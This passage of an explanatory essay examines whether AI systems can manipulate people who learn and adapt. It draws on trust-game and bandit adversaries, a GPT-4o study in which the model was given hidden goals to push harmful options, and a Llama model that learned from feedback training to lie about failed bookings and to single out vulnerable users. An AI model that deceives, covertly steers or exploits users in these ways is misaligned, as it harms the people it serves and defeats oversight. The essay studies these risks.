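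It is also unclear how long this influence lasts. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports one study with 11 people and a drone and another with 20 people driving a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. Earlier methods influenced people in the first few interactions, but over more than 25 interactions people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A robot that kept updating its model of how each person was adapting held its influence better. Sagheb and colleagues class the 2023 Overcooked method as short-term because it assumes that people's strategies always respond to the AI player in the same way. A partner in the kitchen might learn to walk around the AI player to reach the onions, but three short games per condition are too few to show whether this happens.

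## When steering is manipulation

MAX, the trustee trained to maximise its own profit, repaid people generously until they trusted it and then kept their money. The AI player in the kitchen put a plate where its partner would use it. Both were steering, but few people would say the kitchen player manipulated its partner. Researchers who study manipulation by AI systems usually look for four conditions: an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness and harm. Philosophers also ask how the influence affects the person's reasoning.

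### Incentive and intent

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) says a system has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can affect its own reward by influencing that thing. In one example, a system is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The system has an instrumental control incentive over those opinions if the same posts would get a different number of clicks from a user who held the opinions that other posts would have produced.

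In the trust game, a repayment costs MAX money and can benefit it only by raising later investments. Researchers could train a second trustee with the same reward on simulated investors who ignore repayments. This second trustee should learn to repay nothing. If it does, the original MAX's repayments come from its incentive to change what investors do.

Systems trained with the same incentive can learn to behave differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a reward whenever the user watches something. It can show each user their favourite genre or show everyone addictive content. Both policies earn the maximum reward, so training could produce either one. Testing the trained system on a simulated user who watches only their favourite genre would show which policy it learned, because the addictive policy would fail.

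Micah Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the four conditions in 2023, wrote that a manipulative system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive". Ward and colleagues find this imprecise and offer a test for intent. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would serve it just as well, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

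In the two-round trust game from earlier, MAX would earn 75 in total by returning half of the first 30 units, but only 30 by keeping everything. If the investor were certain to invest 20 units in round two whatever MAX did, keeping everything would earn 30 + 60 = 90. MAX would then have no reason to repay, so it intended its repayment to raise the next investment. But MAX doesn't intend the investor's loss. If the experimenter were going to take the same amount from the investor anyway, MAX would still keep the money.

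FAIR, the trustee trained to make both players' earnings equal, also passes the test. Suppose an investor hands over 4 units in the first of two rounds, and will invest 20 in the second after a 75% repayment but nothing after no repayment:

| FAIR's first repayment | Second investment | Smallest possible final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 24 |
| Nothing | 20, guaranteed | 4 |

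Repaying 75% is better than repaying nothing only because it raises the second investment. With that investment guaranteed, repaying nothing leaves a smaller gap.

To run this test on a trained policy, researchers should change the learner model so that the outcome happens anyway, then retrain the policy. Without retraining, the policy might keep doing the same thing even when it no longer helps.

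### Covertness, harm and reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In the bandit task, people saw every reward they won, but not the rule that placed the rewards or the purpose of that rule. A definition of manipulation therefore needs to specify what has to be hidden from the person.

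The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Alan Strudler's account of manipulation, in which the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Researchers could test for this by telling half of the participants how the adversary places rewards. If the bias were 70% among uninformed participants and 55% among informed ones, three quarters of the effect above a 50% baseline would have depended on secrecy.

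But covertness can't be the whole definition of manipulation, because people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are obvious to the person targeted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the person ends up worse off. In nine studies with 10,101 people, they counted manipulative cues in a language model's messages and measured changes in people's beliefs and actions. The number of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so researchers need to measure both.

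Because a reward schedule contains no messages to count, researchers could instead count the non-target rewards that the adversary places on trials when the person is unlikely to find them. To measure harm to the person's outcome, they need a baseline, such as the 200 units that an investor keeps by never investing.

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons and arrange for it to go wrong. His account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits the bandit task. The adversary relied on people learning from their rewards, and it chose rewards that would teach them something false about the other square. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. That definition fits the task badly, since people may have reasoned quite well from the results they saw. Taken literally, it also misses most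 everyday manipulation, though it covers subliminal messages.

Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which means leading someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other faulty state of mind. In the bandit task, researchers could test for false beliefs by asking people how often each square would have given a reward. The right answer is 25% for both. If people who faced the adversary said 30% for the target square and 10% for the other, and people with randomly timed rewards did not, the adversary would have misled the first group.

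Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which work by making it unpleasant to refuse. Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and that influence can be more or less manipulative.

### A tutor that withholds help

A tutor is a good test of these ideas because it deliberately changes what a person can do, and may do so by letting them struggle. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a driving assistant of this kind. Ordinary driving assistance blends the driver's steering with an expert's. This prevents crashes, but drivers can't easily tell which results came from their own actions, so they may learn little.

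The new assistant estimates the learnability of each state, such as a position and speed on a race track:

Learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

It scales this to between 0 and 1 and guides the driver towards states where it is high, while also giving weight to good performance. In those states it provides less help:

Help given = α × (1 − learnability)

If the usual level of help α is 0.8, a state with a learnability of 0.75 gets only 0.2.

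Sixty people took part, 30 racing and 30 parking in a simulator. Ten people in each task practised with the new assistant, ten with ordinary blended help and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

In racing, the new assistant's group improved their lap times about five times as much as the blended group, and had less than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. But those who practised alone improved their lap times the most. The new assistant's group did better at driving smoothly and following an expert's route.

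In parking, its advantage was clearest when people started from an angle they had not tried before, where it produced more than seven times as much improvement as blended help. People with blended help had even fewer collisions while practising.

These results are promising, but ratios based on ten people per group are unreliable. If one group improved by 7 seconds and the other by 1, the ratio would be seven, but one more second of improvement in the weaker group would halve it. The final tests also came right after practice, so they don't show whether the skills lasted.

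The learnability formula also has a weakness, because it can give high scores to states that are too hard for the student, which Srivastava and colleagues intend it to score low. If strong assistance can rescue a driver who would always crash alone, the gap is large, and the formula rates that state as highly learnable.

### Where the conditions disagree

Nobody has run all of these tests on all five cases, so some of the entries below are judgements:

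| Case | Incentive to change the person | Intent | Depends on secrecy | Leaves the person worse off | Misleads the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Often | Yes |
| FAIR | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Usually not | Slightly |
| RaCaS | Only its designers | Only its designers | Probably | By about three cents | Yes |
| Plate near a partner | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | No |
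| Driving tutor | Only its designers | Only its designers | Probably not | No | No |

The criteria of incentive and intent don't separate MAX from FAIR, because both use repayments to raise later investments. These criteria also give a strange result for the tutor, whose planner scores routes by learnability and driving performance but gets no reward for the driver's later skill. The planner would choose the same route if the driver were certain to improve anyway, so by the intent criterion the system doesn't intend to teach, although its designers do. RaCaS, the hand-written rule, steered people about as well as the trained adversary without any reward signal.

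Some philosophers would not call the plate manipulation, because it changes only a person's surroundings. Claudia Mills, for example, reserves the word for influence on someone's inner state. But Iago manipulates Othello by changing only his surroundings, when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. The handkerchief suggests something false, whereas a nearby plate does make the soup easier to serve. The bandit adversary's rewards are more like the handkerchief.

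This also explains why withholding help isn't necessarily manipulative. With less help, the car's behaviour depends more on the drivers' own actions, so they learn more about their own skill from the results. The blended assistance was friendlier but could leave drivers with a false idea of how well they were driving.

### Should manipulation require harm?

The best reason to require harm is that people influence each other all the time, so a law against all influence would be unworkable. Teachers choose which exercises to set, and shops choose what to put at eye level. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Requiring harm also separates MAX from FAIR, which the incentive and intent tests can't do.

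The main objection is that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated. Suppose a teacher tricks a student into taking a course that later gives her a better career. The result may justify the trick, but persuading her honestly would still have been better.

A harm requirement also makes the verdict depend on what the person does. At MAX's average earnings, only people who invested less than about 13.7 units per round ended up worse off than if they had never invested. MAX would therefore have manipulated cautious investors but not bolder ones. Akbulut and colleagues also object that, before a company releases a system, testers can observe its behaviour much more reliably than its eventual effects. They add that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

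Harm seems more useful for judging how serious a case of manipulation is, and whether the law should prohibit it, than for deciding whether something is manipulation.

### Should it require intent?

A definition of manipulation needs some version of intent, or it would include accidents. In the trust game, people also changed how much they invested in response to the random trustee's repayments, but those repayments were not chosen to have that effect. Ward and colleagues' test excludes such cases without requiring a judgment about whether an AI system has a mind.

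RaCaS shows why applying the test only to the system is a mistake. A company could copy a trained adversary's decisions into a fixed rule with no objective of its own. People would have exactly the same experience, but the rule would have no intent.

Tracing intent back to the designers solves this problem for RaCaS, because the two students wanted people to prefer the target. It doesn't work as well for a platform that automatically tests thousands of designs and keeps whichever gets the most clicks, since its designers may never have imagined the tactics it finds. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by trying to get their way while being reckless about how. Michael Klenk similarly emphasises the manipulator's disregard for whether their influence shows people good reasons. Either standard would cover designers who train a system to change people's choices without checking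 how it does so.

### The same method for good ends

Dezfouli and colleagues say that "exactly the same framework" can serve cooperative ends or increase social welfare, and they built FAIR to demonstrate this. In a 2021 news release, CSIRO said that the method can build trust, but also called for governance to prevent misuse. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that systems like their AI player could coach people who lack some of the information the system has.

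The method can be used for good, since changing the adversary's reward was enough to turn the MAX trustee into the FAIR one. But this flexibility also makes it hard for people to protect themselves. Both trustees made generous early repayments to cautious investors, so an investor who received one couldn't tell which trustee they were facing.

Another objection is that people consented to neither use. Participants agreed to an online consent form before each task, and the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues says that the researchers changed the introduction pages to meet ethics requirements. Neither the paper nor the supplement says whether people learned that an AI system would try to steer them. If they didn't, neither the investors who faced FAIR nor those who faced MAX had agreed to the system's goal.

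Psychologists often hide the purpose of an experiment because revealing it would change the results. The stakes in Akbulut and colleagues' studies were small, and the studies ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood what had happened. A debriefing can correct a false impression, but people receive it too late to use it in deciding whether to take part.

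People can consent to being steered without knowing every move in advance. A learner driver could agree to an assistant that sometimes withholds help, without knowing when. An investor could agree to play with a trustee designed to equalize both players' earnings, and might even invest more knowing this. But if MAX's designers told investors that it would repay them at first and keep everything in the last round, few would trust it with much money.

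## Do these experiments show that AI can manipulate people who adapt?

The argument that AI systems can manipulate people who learn and adapt needs roughly five premises:

1. Human learning is regular enough for an AI system to model it from ordinary records.
2. A policy optimised against such a model also steers real people.
3. AI systems in use control enough of what people experience.
4. The training of those systems rewards steering.
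5. People don't notice, or don't adapt in time.

A determined designer could manipulate people if premises 1, 2 and 5 were true. The claim that ordinary products manipulate people without anyone planning it also requires premises 3 and 4. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were true.

### Premise 1: people are regular enough to model

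The bandit adversary's learner model was based on data from 484 people, but a useful model may need far fewer. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin modelled how people use advice from an AI system. Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. For each case, the AI system recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how strongly each feature, such as age or occupation, supported that answer.

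Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task, and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. That is modest for a choice between two answers, since always predicting that people accept the recommendation might come close. But it was accurate enough for the steering described below.

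These records were somewhat unusual, though. Li and Yin varied the explanations, hiding some features and exaggerating others, to see how people would react. The bandit records were also cleaner than most because the reward schedules didn't depend on anyone's choices. A shop's records are messier. If it advertises running shoes mainly to runners, its records will make the advertisements look more persuasive than they are.

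A company can solve this problem by showing some customers a random selection and comparing the results. So premise 1 is doubtful if "ordinary records" means only what a company has already stored, but quite plausible if the company can run experiments on its users.

To influence someone in conversation, a language model may not need records of how people chose in that situation, because it has already learned a great deal about people from text.

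### Premise 2: what works on the model works on people

The bandit adversary's effect on real people was about three quarters as large as its effect on its learner model, and the adversaries in the other two tasks also succeeded. Li and Yin's second experiment adds a case where the AI system controls explanations rather than rewards.

They began with random feature scores and used their network to estimate how likely a person was to give the target answer. They then gradually adjusted the scores to make that answer more likely. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI system's original recommendation, so an explanation could not openly contradict the advice it came with.

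In the adversarial version, the explanations nudged people toward an unfair pattern of answers, such as judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women didn't, whatever the rest of the profile suggested. Between 65 and 92 new participants per task saw these explanations. Others saw the same recommendations with explanations from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods.

Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often people wrongly answered yes, and in how often they wrongly answered no. Across the eight comparisons (two measures in each of four tasks), they report a clear increase in unfairness in three and a borderline increase in one more. When they changed the target to the answer most likely to be correct, people became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks.

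It is unclear how much the learned model contributed. A hand-written rule that gave a large score to the person's sex or race might have had a similar effect, just as RaCaS matched the learned adversary in the bandit task. The network also has no memory, so it treats each decision separately. Participants did learn the correct answers to five practice questions, but before they saw any explanations. The experiment therefore shows that a model of people can help steer their decisions through advice, but not that it can steer what they learn from experience.

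*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* comes closer, because it measures how people behave after the attacks have stopped. In this 2023 study, 225 people identified birds in photographs. They gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was normally 96% accurate, and could then change their own. The researchers made the system give a wrong answer on five of the first 16 photographs. They picked these five at random for some participants, and for others they used a network, trained on the answers of 179 earlier participants, to pick photographs that people would feel sure about.

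The system got all of the next ten photographs right. People relied on it less if its earlier mistakes had been on photographs they felt sure about (p = 0.031). This makes sense, because people recognise a mistake more easily when they know the answer. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between people, and the difference in reported trust was only borderline significant.

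The researchers then built a more advanced attacker. It estimated a person's current level of trust from their past decisions and looked two photographs ahead to decide whether another attack was worthwhile. It did better than simpler strategies, but only against simulated people. In the main test, those simulated people followed the same kind of trust model the attacker used, so the result provides little evidence of how well the attacker would do if the model were wrong.

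Premise 2 therefore has good support in short, simple tasks. None of these experiments tried to steer anyone for weeks, and small errors in a model could add up over that time.

### A test of persuasion

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that sounds most like a direct test of the whole argument. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Each person considered three imaginary situations about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

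Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for example, was cheap at first but needed a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget. Participants rated each option, talked with the AI system for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose a different harmful option and none if they chose the good one. These points appeared only in the prompt and weren't used to train the model. The third version had the same goal, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

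| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 42% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures: 36% for the neutral version and 62% for the hidden goal.) The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. Anyone who can write a prompt could therefore get much the same effect, without a learner model or any training.

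But these results are about persuasion. The AI system influenced participants through what it told them, and the researchers measured the effect straight after the conversation. Nobody bought a tracker or was billed for the subscription, so participants had no results to learn from. The bandit adversary, by contrast, told people nothing and influenced them only through the results of their choices.

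Bad advice may stop working once people experience its results. Someone who picks the cheap tracker finds out about the subscription when the first payment is due, and may then ignore the assistant's next recommendation. A version of the experiment could test this by giving people a budget, charging them for what they chose, and having them make five more purchases with the same assistant. If they still followed its bad advice on the last purchase, the result would be much more worrying.

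The imaginary stakes are another limitation. Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation by language models in public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. They added real stakes, which makes their measurements of behaviour more realistic, but they too studied influence through conversation.

### Premise 3: systems in use control enough

The bandit adversary determined the result of every choice, and participants had no other source of information about the squares. Few real systems have this much control. A recommender system controls which videos someone sees but not whether the person enjoys them, and the person can also hear about videos from friends or use another website.

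Even a little outside information can matter, because learning of one good result from the non-target option can be enough to reverse a person's preference. Suppose an adversary hides all such results, but the person has a 5% chance per choice of hearing about one from somewhere else. The chance that they hear of none over 100 choices is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With a 1% chance per choice, it is about 37%.

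But the budget constraint that limited the bandit adversary doesn't apply to real systems. A shopping website can offer a discount every time someone picks the product it wants to sell, and never offer one on the alternative. A company with partial control and no such constraint could have more influence than the bandit adversary.

Personal agents, AI systems that search, book and buy things for someone, can control more than a recommender can. Suppose an agent looks at 100 hotels and presents three. The person learns how good their chosen hotel is, but nothing about the 97 they never saw. This resembles the bandit task, in which people also saw only the results of the option they chose. The agent may also be the person's only source of information about its own actions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)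 used a simulated booking assistant whose users could not see whether a booking had gone through, so the assistant could tell them it had succeeded when it had failed.

The traveller would eventually discover that lie, because they would have no ticket. An agent that left out a good hotel would be much harder to catch. Control therefore depends more on how many of the results people can check than on how many decisions they hand over.

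None of the studies discussed here measures what share of people's relevant experience a recommender or personal agent controls. Premise 3 is plausible for some decisions, such as which of many similar products to buy, but much less plausible for decisions that people discuss with others or can easily check. Researchers could measure this directly by giving some users a second, independent agent and seeing whether their later choices change.

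### Premise 4: training rewards steering

Dezfouli and colleagues deliberately rewarded their adversaries for steering, but premise 4 requires steering to come from training with some other aim, such as making users happy.

Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. These simulated users had a similar role to a learner model, although the researchers had not fitted them to records of human choices. In each round, Llama talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down.

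The original model behaved well in most situations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

Only some people give a model good ratings for encouraging drug use, and the researchers next made just 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Training rewarded this because encouraging drug use earned good ratings from the vulnerable users and poor ratings from the rest.

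Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. In another attempt, a second language model removed conversations that looked harmful before they could affect training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. After the training with 2% vulnerable users, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

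The most obvious objection is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of real users give ratings like those of the simulated users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led language models to mislead the real people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

A more serious problem for the argument about learning is that the training rewarded the model for getting a good rating within one or two exchanges, not for changing how the user would behave next month. The researchers tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this was unstable and didn't make the model's behaviour significantly worse. This was a limit of their method, and they expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

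One of Williams and colleagues' settings comes close to steering. Users asked whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, then did or didn't do it, and then rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers assumed that users who did it would enjoy it and give better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Like the bandit adversary, the model gained by changing what users did later, but Williams and colleagues accept that this setting was unrealistic.

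Williams and colleagues note that recommender companies also train their systems to satisfy users, either by repeatedly releasing and retraining them or by using simulated users. Earlier researchers had already shown that this training can create an incentive to influence people in harmful ways.

Later work on conversation adds little to premise 4. Sabour and colleagues gave their AI systems the manipulative goal in a prompt, and researchers deliberately trained the wildfire system DiPS to persuade people, so neither study shows what training for user satisfaction produces. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) looks at how users discuss flattery by ChatGPT. Some think the flattery comes from training on human ratings, and others think OpenAI flatters users deliberately to keep them coming back. These comments show that users are suspicious,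 but most users can't know how a company trained its model.

So there is good evidence, mostly from simulations, for premise 4 when flattery and deception bring immediate rewards. There is much less evidence for it when training rewards patient steering over many choices.

### Premise 5: which ways of learning are safe?

Adapting doesn't necessarily protect people from manipulation, because an adversary steers people through the way they adapt. Game theorists have studied which kinds of learning another player can exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a repeated game between a learner and an "optimizer" who knows how the learner learns.

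The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest average score the optimizer could get through commitment alone, without exploiting the learning process. It assumes that the optimizer announces a strategy, which may include randomness, and must keep to it, and that the learner then makes the best possible reply.

A learner has no regret if, in the long run, no single action would have earned them significantly more per round than what they did. This sounds like sensible learning, but it isn't always enough. The following game is a version of one that Deng and colleagues use, with their very small bonus for Left set to 0.1. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's score and the second is the learner's:

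| Optimizer's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

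Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Deng and colleagues call learners who do roughly this "mean-based", and several popular learning algorithms belong to this group. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The learner's running totals for the three actions are:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the learner does next |
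|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Plays Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds because Middle did so badly in the first half that its total catches up only at the end. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 900 in total, although commitment alone would have earned it nothing.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. No single action would have done better over the whole game, so they have no regret. But if they had played Middle every time they played Right, they would have earned 450 more. A learner who avoids this kind of mistake has no *swap* regret, meaning they could not have gained significantly by replacing one of their actions with another wherever they used it. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner. They also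 prove that with only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret.

Good learners can be steered in the two-square bandit task, even though they are safe from losing rewards. People who faced RaCaS won about as much on average as they would have by always choosing either square, so they had almost no regret of either kind, yet they came to prefer the target. A learner could choose the target every time and still have no regret. The theorem limits what an optimizer can gain beyond commitment, and commitment alone can achieve a lot when the learner has no reason to prefer either option.

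A trustee could also earn more by making a binding promise than by tricking the investor. Suppose the trustee in the trust game committed to returning just over a third of the tripled sum. An investor who cared only about money would then invest all 20 units every round, and the trustee would keep almost 400 units over ten rounds, compared with MAX's average of 273. Real investors might reject such an unequal deal, so we don't know whether MAX earned more than it could have with an honest promise.

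Later theory shows how much the optimizer needs to know. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies players who know that their opponents use Q-learning. These players treat the opponents' Q-values as the state of the environment, much as the bandit adversary used the learner model's hidden state. An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's preferences has to discover them through play, which can take a long time even when the learner is easy to exploit. In one example from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but far more slowly against a learner with no swap regret. Facing several learners at once can also weaken the optimizer. In a counterexample from *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), an optimizer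 with two no-regret opponents earns less than the Stackelberg value.

These results apply to long games and precisely defined algorithms. People in a 100-trial experiment may not satisfy either definition of regret, and they often can't check for mistakes because they don't see what reward the other option would have given.

### Do people notice?

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the altered explanations, because they rated them about as useful, clear and trustworthy as the standard ones. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't compare the two, and Li and Yin didn't ask them whether they thought the explanations had been altered. The ratings show that the manipulation didn't put people off, but they don't rule out that some people suspected it.

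In the study by Sabour and colleagues, 87% of people found the version of the AI with a hidden goal helpful in the purchase scenarios. Without being asked, 13% of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% for the version that also had a list of tactics and none for the neutral version. The list of tactics made the manipulation easier to spot but no more effective.

Noticing a problem doesn't always protect people. In the bird study, the attack worked because people noticed the AI system's mistakes. They didn't know that someone had chosen when those mistakes would happen. After the system got 5 of 16 photographs wrong, they sensibly relied on it less, but it would be right every time from then on.

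### Warnings and repeated encounters

Experiments that warned people about biased AI systems have had quite different results. In one, about 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking while an AI system suggested how to continue their sentences. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026), their opinions moved towards the system's position, and telling them about its bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that most participants denied that the suggestions had influenced them.

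A more pointed warning worked better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The warning therefore made people less willing to accept a correction that would have helped them.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to learning. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system helped with the first 60 images but always gave the wrong answer for one type, in which 60% of the cells were dark. Participants then classified 25 more images without its help.

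In their second experiment, half of the 198 participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The average error rates on the affected type of image were:

| Group | With the AI system | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | About 30% | About 28% |
| Warning | 17% | About 14% |

People kept making the AI system's mistake after it was removed, so it had steered them. A warning roughly halved this effect. In a third experiment, people who had used the AI system and received a warning still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

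Even without a warning, 82% of people said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI system's answers. The system's influence was also very crude, because it made the same mistake every time and didn't react to anyone. An adversary that gave wrong answers only when a person was likely to accept them could be harder to resist.

Repeated exposure gives people more chances to notice manipulation. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that attacks on an AI adviser are self-limiting, because people stop relying on it after a few obvious mistakes. In their simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective. But they also point out that when an adviser is right at first, people can start checking it less and miss a later error.

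In practice, people's trust may fall quite slowly. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people a series of answers from an AI system, most of them wrong but persuasively explained. Average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. People were much better at spotting wrong answers to easy questions, rating their trust in them at 3.7, compared with 5.0 for correct answers. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones.

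The same study found that average trust fell to about 2 after people had detected ten wrong answers in a row. This may exaggerate how much people learned, because the researchers counted a wrong answer as detected if someone gave it a low trust score. Anyone with ten detections in a row had therefore already given ten low scores, and many of these people may have been suspicious from the beginning.

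Some people do change their behaviour outside the laboratory. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery, stopped having conversations with it and now use it only for practical tasks. But people who don't notice flattery won't write about it, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such changes are. The robot study by Sagheb and colleagues is better evidence that people adapt, but it also suggests that adapting protects them less against a robot that keeps updating its model of them.

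The biggest gap in the evidence for premise 5 is that nobody seems to have warned people about an adversary trained on a learner model, or brought the same people back to face it again. An experiment could run the bandit task in three weekly sessions, explain to half the participants how the adversary hides rewards, and change the target square each week. Before the third session, the researchers could refit the learner model to everyone's new choices and train a new adversary. If the bias toward the target fell from 70% to 55% in the second session and stayed there in the third, people would have learned to protect themselves. If it went back to 70%, that protection would have lasted only until the adversary was retrained.
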